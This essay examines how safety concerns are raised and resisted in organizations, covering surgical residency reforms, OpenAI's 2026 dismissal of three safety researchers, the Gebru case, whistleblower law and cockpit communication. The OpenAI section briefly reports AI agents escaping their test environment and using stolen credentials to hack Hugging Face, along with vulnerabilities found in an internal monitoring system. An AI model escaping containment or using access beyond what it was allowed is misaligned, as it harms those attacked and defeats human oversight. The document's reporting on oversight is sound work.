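Kellogg argues that neither a more open culture nor higher prestige explains the change at Advent, because supporters there did not attempt it in evening meetings where opponents were present. The hospital had also assigned residents to teams at random before the year began, so the boldest supporters had not chosen to work together. This comparison within Advent is stronger evidence than the comparison between hospitals, which differed in other ways. Kellogg also developed her explanation after she knew which hospital had changed, and she cut her weekly hours at Bayshore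 from at least 20 to about five once practices there seemed settled.

### How opponents broke a coalition

A later study showed that private meeting places were not enough. Kellogg (2012), in *Making the Cut*, compared Advent with a third hospital, Calhoun, using 59 interviews with chief residents and interns before the change and at the end of the year. Calhoun's supporters organized themselves in evening meetings like Advent's. They started with a slightly larger majority, 13 of the 16 residents interviewed, compared with 10 of 14 at Advent. By the end of the year, only 19 percent of the Calhoun residents consistently followed the new practices, while all of those at Advent did.

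Opponents at both hospitals had tried to separate the men who supported shorter hours from the women who did. They described handing off work as feminine and called men who did it "weak" or "softies." They also rewarded men who gave up the new practices with friendship and interesting operations, and excluded those who didn't. These tactics made it personally harder to agree with the supporters, but didn't address their arguments about patients or training.

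Kellogg argues that the tactic worked at Calhoun because men there already felt their position was threatened. By chance, three of Calhoun's eight chief residents that year were women, compared with one of seven at Advent. Calhoun's women also dressed and behaved more like the high-status men. All seven male supporters at Calhoun worried about seeming feminine, while none of the six at Advent did. The male chiefs at Calhoun gave up the new practices, and the male interns then did the same.

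The female interns at Calhoun kept handing off work when their chief was a woman but stopped when their chief was a man. If general fatigue or doubts about patient care had ended the reform, they would have had no obvious reason to treat male and female chiefs differently.

Calhoun is also an unusually clear case of preference falsification. One male chief who had supported the reform called the surgical culture "barbarous" but said he "would never say that in front of a staff surgeon." He told Kellogg because the interview was anonymous. Several male interns admitted that they stayed late to keep their reputation as strong residents, doing paperwork the night team could almost always have handled. This made them seem to their colleagues to want long hours. Calhoun's residents also falsified the time sheets they submitted to the accreditor, so that they seemed to work short hours.

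Kellogg's explanation for Calhoun rests on 30 residents at two hospitals, and Calhoun made its attempt a year after Advent. Advent is also the only success in either study, so we can't tell which of its features mattered. At all three hospitals, the directors supported shorter hours and the accreditor demanded them, so staff who take up a safety cause against their own management may need much more than a private room and a loyal coalition. Kellogg measured whether residents changed how they worked, so the findings don't show whether patients became safer.

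Even at Advent, opponents gave way because work was going undone, not because they lost the argument about patient care. The supporters' coalition held, so interns kept handing off work that opponents refused to take, and the staff surgeons blamed the chief residents for the unfinished tasks. The chiefs who had resisted decided that getting the work done mattered more than training interns in the old way, and they began to cooperate. They acknowledged only afterward that handing off work did not harm patients.

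## When the dispute turns to the person: dismissed safety staff

Opponents of shorter hours at Calhoun won largely by attacking the men who supported the change, and hardly had to discuss patients. An employer can shift an argument from a risk to a person more formally, by accusing someone of misconduct and dismissing them. Colleagues then have to judge whether that person behaved properly as well as whether the warning was sound.

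On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the three said they had been doing their jobs. Google and OpenAI had parted with safety and ethics researchers in similar disputes in 2020 and 2024, and people still disagree about those cases too.

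### How an argument about risk becomes one about conduct

Safety researchers are unusually exposed to accusations of mishandling information. They spend much of their time finding problems with their employer's products and showing the evidence to people who can judge it, some of whom work elsewhere. Confidentiality rules at technology companies tend to be broad, so someone who regularly shares such findings may well break a rule eventually, or come close enough for a manager to object.

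A charge of misconduct is also easier to decide than a dispute over risk. Nobody can prove that a future AI model will hide its intentions, but an investigator with an employee's phone can quickly find out whom the employee messaged. The employer writes the rules, runs the investigation and chooses the penalty, all without having to answer the employee's warning.

A person who leaks documents can still be right about a danger, but a finding of misconduct damages their standing, and colleagues pay less attention to someone they no longer trust. It can also split people who share a concern. A researcher who agreed with all of Korbak's technical worries might still disapprove of how he talked to outsiders. When the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger left OpenAI in 2024, she wrote that technology companies can weaken their critics by trying to "sow division among those raising concerns" (Fortune,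 2024).

### OpenAI's charge

In July, before the three dismissals, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang, a program manager on the safety team, had coined the term "pacing" for a proposal about the speed of AI development.

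METR published its report in late August. On September 1, The Information reported concerns about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. On September 12, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers within about three weeks of that promise.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's first statement, which accused the researchers of handling information "outside established company procedures" and "breaking the trust essential to our work." OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations. On October 9, it added that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or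 speaking out."

OpenAI did not say which policies it meant, what the information was or who had received it. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had similarly accused him of a lack of candor without giving an example. Employers often have legitimate reasons to withhold such details, which could expose the company to a defamation claim, invade the former employees' privacy or reveal the information it was trying to protect. But without them, nobody outside the company could check the accusation.

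### The researchers' answer

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI had not published any accusations, so in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* they responded to those they had heard from managers or through rumor.

- **Contact with METR.** Korbak says a manager told him, aloud and never in writing, that OpenAI was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on, and Korbak made every effort to follow them as they then stood.
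- **Work on monitorability.** Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read this chain of thought for signs of trouble. Monitorability is the degree to which that works. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving it, which required a lot of contact with outsiders. The three wrote that board members and senior executives knew about these efforts, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them.
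- **An executive's email.** Wang had access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. The letter explains that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and that the department failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared mixed in with her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to cut off her access.
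- **The leak.** All three denied being the source of The Information's article and said they did not know who was. They argued that they had no motive, because the article harmed their own effort to get companies to limit designs that are hard to monitor.

They also mentioned a rumor about a memo for the board that someone had shared. They wrote that OpenAI had never asked them about it, so they had no chance to reply.

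The three concede some points in their letter. They do not deny that Balesni gave documents to people outside the company or that Wang read an email meant for someone else. They also write that Korbak "made every effort" to comply, which is more cautious than writing that he complied. Their main defense is that the rules were unsettled and they followed the working norms of the time. OpenAI says that the policies were clear. This disagreement is the easiest in the case to check, because a dated copy of the policies and the instructions Korbak received about METR would help greatly to resolve it.

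The letter is also milder than its signers' individual posts. In it they worry that norms are shifting and that abrupt dismissals will frighten their former colleagues. On X, Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation." Wang warned employees that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next." These posts describe retaliation, which is a much more serious charge than unclear rules and requires evidence of what the managers intended.

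### An appeal to OpenAI's own values

Korbak and colleagues wrote as loyal insiders. They called their work on the Hugging Face investigation one of their proudest achievements and listed their credentials, which helped restore the standing that the dismissals had damaged. They asked OpenAI to keep its promises about outside auditors, preserve monitorability, and let safety staff talk openly with other organizations under written rules. They supported the first request with Altman's own pledge and the second with a quote from Jakub Pachocki, a leader of OpenAI's research, who had called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction."

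Near the end they wrote, "As we know, OpenAI is nothing without its people." Employees had posted the same slogan across social media in November 2023 while demanding Altman's return. In Benford and Snow's terms, this is amplification. Executives who had benefited from the slogan in 2023 could hardly reject it in 2026. But in 2023 hundreds of people had backed it with a threat to leave, which Korbak, Wang and Balesni could not do because they had already lost their jobs.

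### The Signal messages

The most specific account of the evidence against the researchers came two weeks later from the Wall Street Journal, not in a statement from OpenAI. The Journal reported on October 22 that security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarizes the report and adds that OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the firings.

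Someone who already suspected the researchers would see disappearing messages as destroyed evidence, while someone who trusted them would see an ordinary precaution to keep sensitive discussions off a lost phone. Since the messages are gone, neither can easily prove the other wrong.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the three of passing model designs to an outside expert, which they deny, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A company that thinks it has just found a spy will probably enforce its information rules more strictly than before. That would explain how the researchers could sincerely believe they had kept to the norms while OpenAI sincerely believed they had betrayed its trust.

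According to the summary at the top of Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), OpenAI fired the researchers for mishandling information, and they had been fighting to keep AI systems' workings visible and to let outsiders examine them. Both claims can be accurate, and they don't establish whether the fight had anything to do with the firing.

### Why outsiders can rarely tell

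An observer learns something from an event only if one explanation makes it more likely than the other. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that OpenAI acted on a serious breach and that it used a trivial one as a pretext. A company with a strong case might issue a vague statement 90 percent of the time, on its lawyers' advice, and a company with a pretext might do so 95 percent of the time. After the vague statement, the chance of a pretext is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent, barely above the 50 percent the observer started with. The researchers' denials are no more informative, since most people fired for alleged misconduct deny it, whether or not they are guilty.

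Evidence about how the company treated other people would be much more informative. Records might show, for example, that several colleagues used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs. If such records would exist in 60 percent of pretextual dismissals and only 10 percent of honest ones, finding them would raise the probability of pretext to about 86 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why people argue for months over a public statement without settling the dispute while the personnel records that might settle it remain confidential.

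The calculation also treats the two explanations as alternatives, but managers can have mixed motives. An employee may have broken a rule that the manager would have overlooked in someone less troublesome.

METR's work for OpenAI provides a little evidence of this kind, though it is ambiguous. EconoTimes reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, tested the company's internal monitoring system from July 21 to August 11 and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR did not check the fixes. Findings like these could have made managers resent the employees who worked most closely with outsiders. But OpenAI had allowed the tests, and it kept working with METR after the dismissals.

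### Outside evaluators after the dismissals

Korbak and colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or limit what auditors could see. By late November, the outcome was mixed. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would place staff inside the company. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo. OpenAI would have been unlikely to choose these partners if it were trying to cut ties with the researchers' professional circle.

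The access was narrower than Altman had promised. Apollo said that if employees who were not on an approved list contacted its assessors, the assessors would have to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

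Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff work on site and examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. This work is useful, but its scope is fixed, unlike an employee's access. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program and praised the choice of partners, but agreed that it fell short of the promise.

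The researchers' third request was that OpenAI write down how staff may work with outside safety groups. The new rules do this, but only for these four organizations. An employee who follows the approved list is safer from a charge of misconduct than Korbak was, but the list also makes it harder for an employee with an unwelcome concern to reach an assessor without the company knowing.

The dismissals stood. Forlini described continuing debate among OpenAI's staff in October, and the company answered the letter with an internal memo as well as its public statement, but staff did not threaten to resign en masse as they had after Altman's removal. The oversight bodies to which the three wrote are better placed than the public to judge the case, because they can examine confidential records and report a conclusion without publishing them. That conclusion would persuade employees only if the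 employees believed the bodies were independent of the managers who had done the firing.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru shows that publishing the facts does not always end the argument. Gebru co-led the company's Ethical AI team. In fall 2020, she and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental harm and their tendency to reproduce bias. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

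Gebru replied that she wanted to know who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said, and that if Google refused, she would work out a date to leave. She also sent an email to a group of colleagues that sharply criticized the company's diversity efforts. On December 2 a manager replied that Google would not meet her conditions and was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, because parts of her email to colleagues were inconsistent with what the company expected of a manager.

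Google said that Gebru had resigned, and she said that the company had fired her. They agreed about most of the correspondence but not about whether it amounted to a resignation. Gebru had offered to leave later, on certain conditions. That is not quite a resignation, but Google could say that it had only accepted the choice she gave it. Google weakened that argument by making her departure immediate and citing her email to colleagues as the reason, since an employer doesn't normally need a disciplinary reason to accept a resignation.

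The two sides divided in the same way over the review of Gebru's paper. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had submitted it for approval a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team answered that many other papers had been approved with a day's notice or less. Such a comparison can help show whether a rule is honest or a pretext, and this one counted against Google. Reuters reported later that month that Google had begun an extra review of papers on sensitive topics, and had asked authors in at least three cases not to portray its technology negatively. The reviewers may also have had sound criticisms, since a company can censor a paper that has real faults.

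Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outsiders signed a petition supporting Gebru. Chief executive Sundar Pichai apologized that her departure had led some people to question their place at Google, but he did not say that Google had acted wrongly in parting with her. Gebru did not return, and in February 2021 the company announced new procedures for sensitive departures and changes to how it reviews research.

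On the same day, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the Ethical AI team with Gebru. Mitchell had been searching her own work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said that Mitchell had broken its security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Employees who suspect retaliation need documents to prove it, but gathering them can give the employer a valid reason to fire them.

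### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the "Right to Warn"

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team that studied how to control very capable AI, reportedly for leaking (Fortune, 2024). In a podcast interview two months later, Aschenbrenner said the dispute had begun earlier, when he wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He said that after a security incident he sent the memo to some board members, and OpenAI's HR department gave him a warning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, recommends Aschenbrenner's full answer to anyone who wants to know why he left.

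The alleged leak concerned a different document, a set of ideas about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed the sensitive parts and that sharing ideas this way was normal at the time. He also said managers told him that the security memo was why they had dismissed him instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI replied that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his claims.

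In 2026 the three researchers made nearly the same defense as Aschenbrenner, including that sensitive details had been removed before sharing. The repetition supports their claim that OpenAI's staff regularly worked this way. It also weakens any claim that they couldn't have foreseen the danger, because after 2024 safety staff had reason to know they could lose their jobs if an edited document reached the wrong people. Korbak is in a stronger position than Aschenbrenner on this point, since OpenAI had assigned him to talk to METR.

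In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to create an anonymous channel to directors, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. A few weeks earlier, Vox had reported that former OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticize the company, and OpenAI had then said it would drop the practice.

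Platformer noted that the signers gave few details about the dangers they had in mind. Confidentiality may explain this, but readers still had to take the danger on trust, just as OpenAI later asked them to do with the misconduct.

### How common retaliation is, and whether it silences others

Surveys show that retaliation is common, but the rate depends heavily on whom researchers ask. In *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), the US Merit Systems Protection Board compared its 1992 and 2010 surveys of federal employees. In both years, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced reprisals or threats.

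In *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999), Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe found that 69 percent of the whistleblowers they studied had lost their jobs or had to retire. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined alleged frauds in large American companies. Of the employees who had revealed a fraud under their own names, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

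The higher figures come from people whose disputes had become serious, while the federal surveys also include people whose managers fixed the problem. A safety researcher who mentions a worry to a supervisor probably faces odds closer to the lower figure, or better, and one whose dispute reaches the newspapers faces odds closer to the higher figures. All three sources rely largely on employees' own accounts of why they suffered, and employers dispute those reasons.

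There is less evidence about the people who stay. In a 2024 interview with Fortune, Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter after leaving OpenAI, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of very capable AI. He was close to events, but he was also a critic and had no measurements. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in various industries, and 85 percent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason they gave was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers, which a person can feel without having seen a colleague fired.

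Fear may also affect what people say they would do more than what they actually do. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people and found that personal traits and workplace conditions predicted intentions to report wrongdoing better than they predicted actual reports. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's surveys, federal employees cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about unpleasant consequences for themselves. If AI researchers are similar, OpenAI could do more to keep people talking by visibly acting on their concerns than by promising not to punish them. The chilling effect that the three researchers feared is still plausible, but nobody has published a comparison of how often OpenAI's staff raised concerns before and after October 2026.

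### What the law now protects

The "Right to Warn" signers complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. The European Union has since closed part of this gap. Since August 2026, its general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report dangers as well as violations.

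California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is the law that matters most to OpenAI's staff. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report such dangers internally.

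The law protects only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. METR and Ryan Greenblatt are none of these, so if the three researchers had sued under this law, their conversations with outsiders would have helped them little. They would have needed to show that OpenAI punished them for concerns they had raised inside the company or with the government.

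Under the act, an employee who meets these conditions has to show only that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A statement about trust would not meet that standard. OpenAI would have to produce the policy, prove the breach, and perhaps explain how it had treated other employees who did the same thing.

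A retaliation lawsuit would bring out records that the public argument lacks, but it could take years, and many such cases end in confidential settlements. Colleagues decide how to describe the dismissal within days. Until a court rules, neither retaliation nor misconduct has been proved, so employees can cite the lack of proof to defend whichever side they believe, the company or the researchers.

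## The wording of a safety request

Korbak, Wang and Balesni worded their letter to suit its readers, quoting OpenAI's own slogan and promises, but the dismissals stood. Advice on raising a safety concern often assumes that wording decides whether a request succeeds. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption on pilots, employees promoting a cause and people who knew of wrongdoing. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies acted on the same assumption when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter about the speed of AI development that does not contain the word "pause".

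### How pilots correct each other

An airline captain outranks the first officer, but each is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication* (Fischer and Orasanu, 1999) describes four studies of how pilots do this. In the first, the researchers gave 157 male pilots from three US airlines eight short descriptions of incidents, such as a colleague flying toward a storm 25 miles ahead. The pilots wrote down exactly what they would say to get the colleague to act, and the researchers sorted the requests into six types.

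| Type of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Crew obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

In Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, captains mostly gave commands, while first officers mostly hinted. Both became more direct as the danger grew: commands rose from 47 to 63 percent of captains' requests, and direct requests (commands, obligations and suggestions) rose from 24 to 47 percent of first officers'. Even then, first officers used hints more than any other type of request. Fischer and Orasanu found similar differences by rank among 376 pilots from three European countries, though the gap was narrower.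 In a small sample of American women pilots, rank again mattered more than gender.

The researchers then asked 63 pilots from one US airline to imagine that they had made the mistake themselves, and to rate from 1 to 9 how well each request would get them to do what the speaker wanted. Captains and first officers both rated obligation statements above commands, even in dangerous situations. An obligation statement names the action, as a command does, but the speaker appeals to a duty the whole crew shares. The pilots also gave higher ratings to requests that included a reason, and did not find these any less direct.

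These were first reactions on paper, and nobody tested what a first officer would say after the captain ignored one warning. The top rating was for requests "highly appropriate to the problem while maintaining a positive crew climate," so a tactful request that a busy captain would ignore could still score well. Fischer and Orasanu report which differences between the types of request were statistically significant, but not how large they were.

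Captains in the rating study also rated hints favorably, but evidence from real cockpits is less favorable. Fischer cites Charlotte Linde's 1988 finding that captains were less likely to act on indirect suggestions from first officers than on direct ones. Fischer and Orasanu give the example of an Air Florida jet that crashed into the Potomac River on January 13, 1982, with snow and ice on the aircraft. While they waited to take off, the first officer pointed out icicles and called de-icing "a losing battle." His only proposal was to check the ice again, and the captain answered that they would be leaving in a minute. During the takeoff run, the first officer said the engine readings did not seem right, but he never said that they should stop. When the captain disagreed, the first officer said that maybe the readings were right after all.

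Rockwell also only hinted on the morning of the Challenger launch, when it told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight and left NASA to work out what to do. But Thiokol's engineers had explicitly recommended against launching the night before, and they were still overruled. Plain wording helps the listener recognize a request, but it does not help much when the listener understands the request and rejects it.

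Hospitals try to standardize the words staff use to raise a safety concern. TeamSTEPPS, a US government training program for medical teams, teaches staff to say "I am concerned," then "I am uncomfortable," then "this is a safety issue." Someone who has learned the sequence does not have to invent a tactful way to challenge a senior surgeon during an operation, and a surgeon who has also learned it should recognize the third phrase as an objection. However, the script does not propose an action, and Fischer and Orasanu's findings suggest that a nurse would do better to add one, such as counting the sponges again.

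### Moral and business arguments

Employees who want their company to act on a social issue tend to believe they should make a business case. Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) argue in *The money or the morals?* that moral language works better, especially when the speaker ties it to the organization's own values or mission. They base this on three surveys and an experiment.

Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* describes a survey in which 141 working adults recalled raising a social issue with a superior. The issues ranged from local charity to race, gender and disaster relief. Moral arguments had worked best when they also fitted the organization's values. In another survey, of 88 pairs of employees and managers, the employees reported what arguments they had used, and the managers rated how persuasive the employees had been and whether the organization had responded.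 This is a better design than asking one person for both, because people who are proud of their argument may exaggerate its success. Again, moral language linked to the organization's mission did better than moral language without that link, and better than economic language.

In the experiment, the researchers asked 170 adults to imagine supervising staff at a manufacturing company where an employee had proposed a green technology. Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money* quotes Mayer as saying that the economic argument did better than the moral one in this experiment. Mayer suggested that participants may have been acting out how they thought managers ought to decide. Mayer and colleagues still count the experiment as support for their hypothesis, which concerns the combination of moral language and fit with the company's mission. These statements can both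 be true if the economic argument did better on average and the moral argument became more effective when it matched the mission.

Of the four studies, only the experiment controlled what people heard. In the surveys, employees chose their own arguments, and those who worked for sympathetic managers may have felt freer to talk about right and wrong. If so, the managers' sympathy would explain much of the moral language's apparent success. None of the issues was a request to stop dangerous work, which costs more than a charity drive and may embarrass whoever approved the work.

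The researchers found that moral language worked by making managers anticipate guilt, not by inspiring them to do good. Managers can anticipate guilt only about breaking a commitment they recognize. An employee who wants to realign a safety request with the company's values might therefore do better to cite a promise the company has already made, as Korbak and colleagues did with Altman's pledge on outside access, than to talk about the value of human life in general.

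Research on strangers suggests that the gains from matching a message to its audience may be small. *Green and Good?* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 715 American adults read climate messages with different moral frames. Messages that matched readers' moral values were no more effective than others, but readers thought less of messages that clashed with their values. The University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* summarizes a meta-analysis by Xu and coauthors. They found that moral appeals worked better when they mentioned what other people do or approve of, and worse when the language was assertive, which agrees with the pilots' low ratings for commands. They found no condition in which moral appeals had a negative effect overall, which casts some doubt on Mayer's warning that purely moral language might backfire.

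### Fairness, loyalty and reporting wrongdoing

People who consider reporting a colleague often feel torn between fairness to outsiders and loyalty to the group. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) tested whether drawing attention to either value changes what people do. All participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

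In one experiment, 142 people wrote short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative for seven offenses, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who had argued for fairness averaged 4.98, and those who had argued for loyalty averaged 4.47, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations (*d* = 0.47). At that effect size, a random person from the fairness group would be more willing to report than a random person from the loyalty group about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the essays had no effect.

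The researchers worried that participants had guessed the experiment's purpose, so they repeated it with 151 people and presented the essay and the questions as separate studies. The effect was smaller (*d* = 0.36). In a further experiment, 157 people wrote about fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers and then saw a careless piece of work, supposedly by the previous participant. Those who wrote about fairness were more inclined to say that this person had broken the rules and should be barred from future studies (*d* = 0.37).

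These effects are moderate and fairly consistent, but they apply to people deciding whether to speak up. Waytz and colleagues changed what potential reporters were thinking about and did not vary the wording of a report or measure how anyone received it. Reporting an anonymous stranger for sloppy typing also carries none of the risks of accusing a manager. In the first experiment, the essays most affected people's willingness to report relatives and friends and hardly affected their willingness to report strangers, which suggests that loyalty matters most among people who are close.

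*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, using the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey of 42,020 federal employees. The main comparison was between 1,764 people who had seen illegal or wasteful activity and reported it to someone with authority, and 1,312 who had seen it and done nothing. Each additional point on a five-point scale of concern for others was associated with 32 percent higher odds of reporting, and each additional point on a four-point scale of loyalty with about 12 percent lower odds. Since 57 percent of this group had reported, one more point of concern for others corresponds to a reporting rate of roughly 64 percent, and one more point of loyalty to a rate of roughly 54 percent.

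The loyalty result became statistically marginal once the researchers accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost. The employees also described their values after deciding whether to report, so some may have adjusted them to fit the decision. Only 4 percent of the wrongdoing involved a danger to public health or safety, while 60 percent involved waste.

Someone drafting a safety request needs to keep colleagues from hearing it as disloyal. Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting a report as a "larger loyalty" to society as a whole, but they did not test the idea. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) develop it further, arguing that potential whistleblowers also choose between different loyalties and that reminders of the wider groups employees belong to may make reporting easier. An engineer who says "we promised our users" is asking colleagues to think of a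 wider group than the team. This argument will probably persuade people who already feel responsible for users, but it may irritate a team that feels attacked by outsiders.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Unlike a request to a captain, which has to persuade only one person, an open letter has to persuade many people to sign before it can put pressure on anyone. Its drafters therefore have an additional reason to avoid words that would put off some potential signers.

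Employees of several leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need the option to gain time, they argued, but competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that countries and companies would need if they chose to pace automated AI development.

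Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures at the launch. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 the next day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by August 2. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

### Why "pacing," and why tools

Jasmine Wang's term, "pacing," allows AI development to continue at a faster or slower speed, whereas "pausing" means stopping it. People who want development to continue can therefore support pacing without contradicting themselves. One OpenAI employee who signed as viemccoy told followers, many of whom favor rapid progress, "I'm not in favor of stopping."

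The word "pause" was also associated with an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. Because the letter specified an action, a threshold and a period, anyone could see that the leading companies did not comply. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, founded a competing AI company the same year, which made it easy for critics to attribute the letter to rivalry.

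The 2026 signers asked for preparation for a possible slowdown, which is easier to defend than a halt. People who think a slowdown is unnecessary today can still want a plan for one. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be needed, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. The signers also had less to prove than advocates of an immediate pause, because they only had to show that the danger might become serious enough to justify one, not that it already was.

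Most people will learn of a letter from a headline, which may not preserve the drafters' careful wording. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, reported that the staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the request more accurately, as one for tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary.

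### Who signed

Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask from the evening of the launch.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

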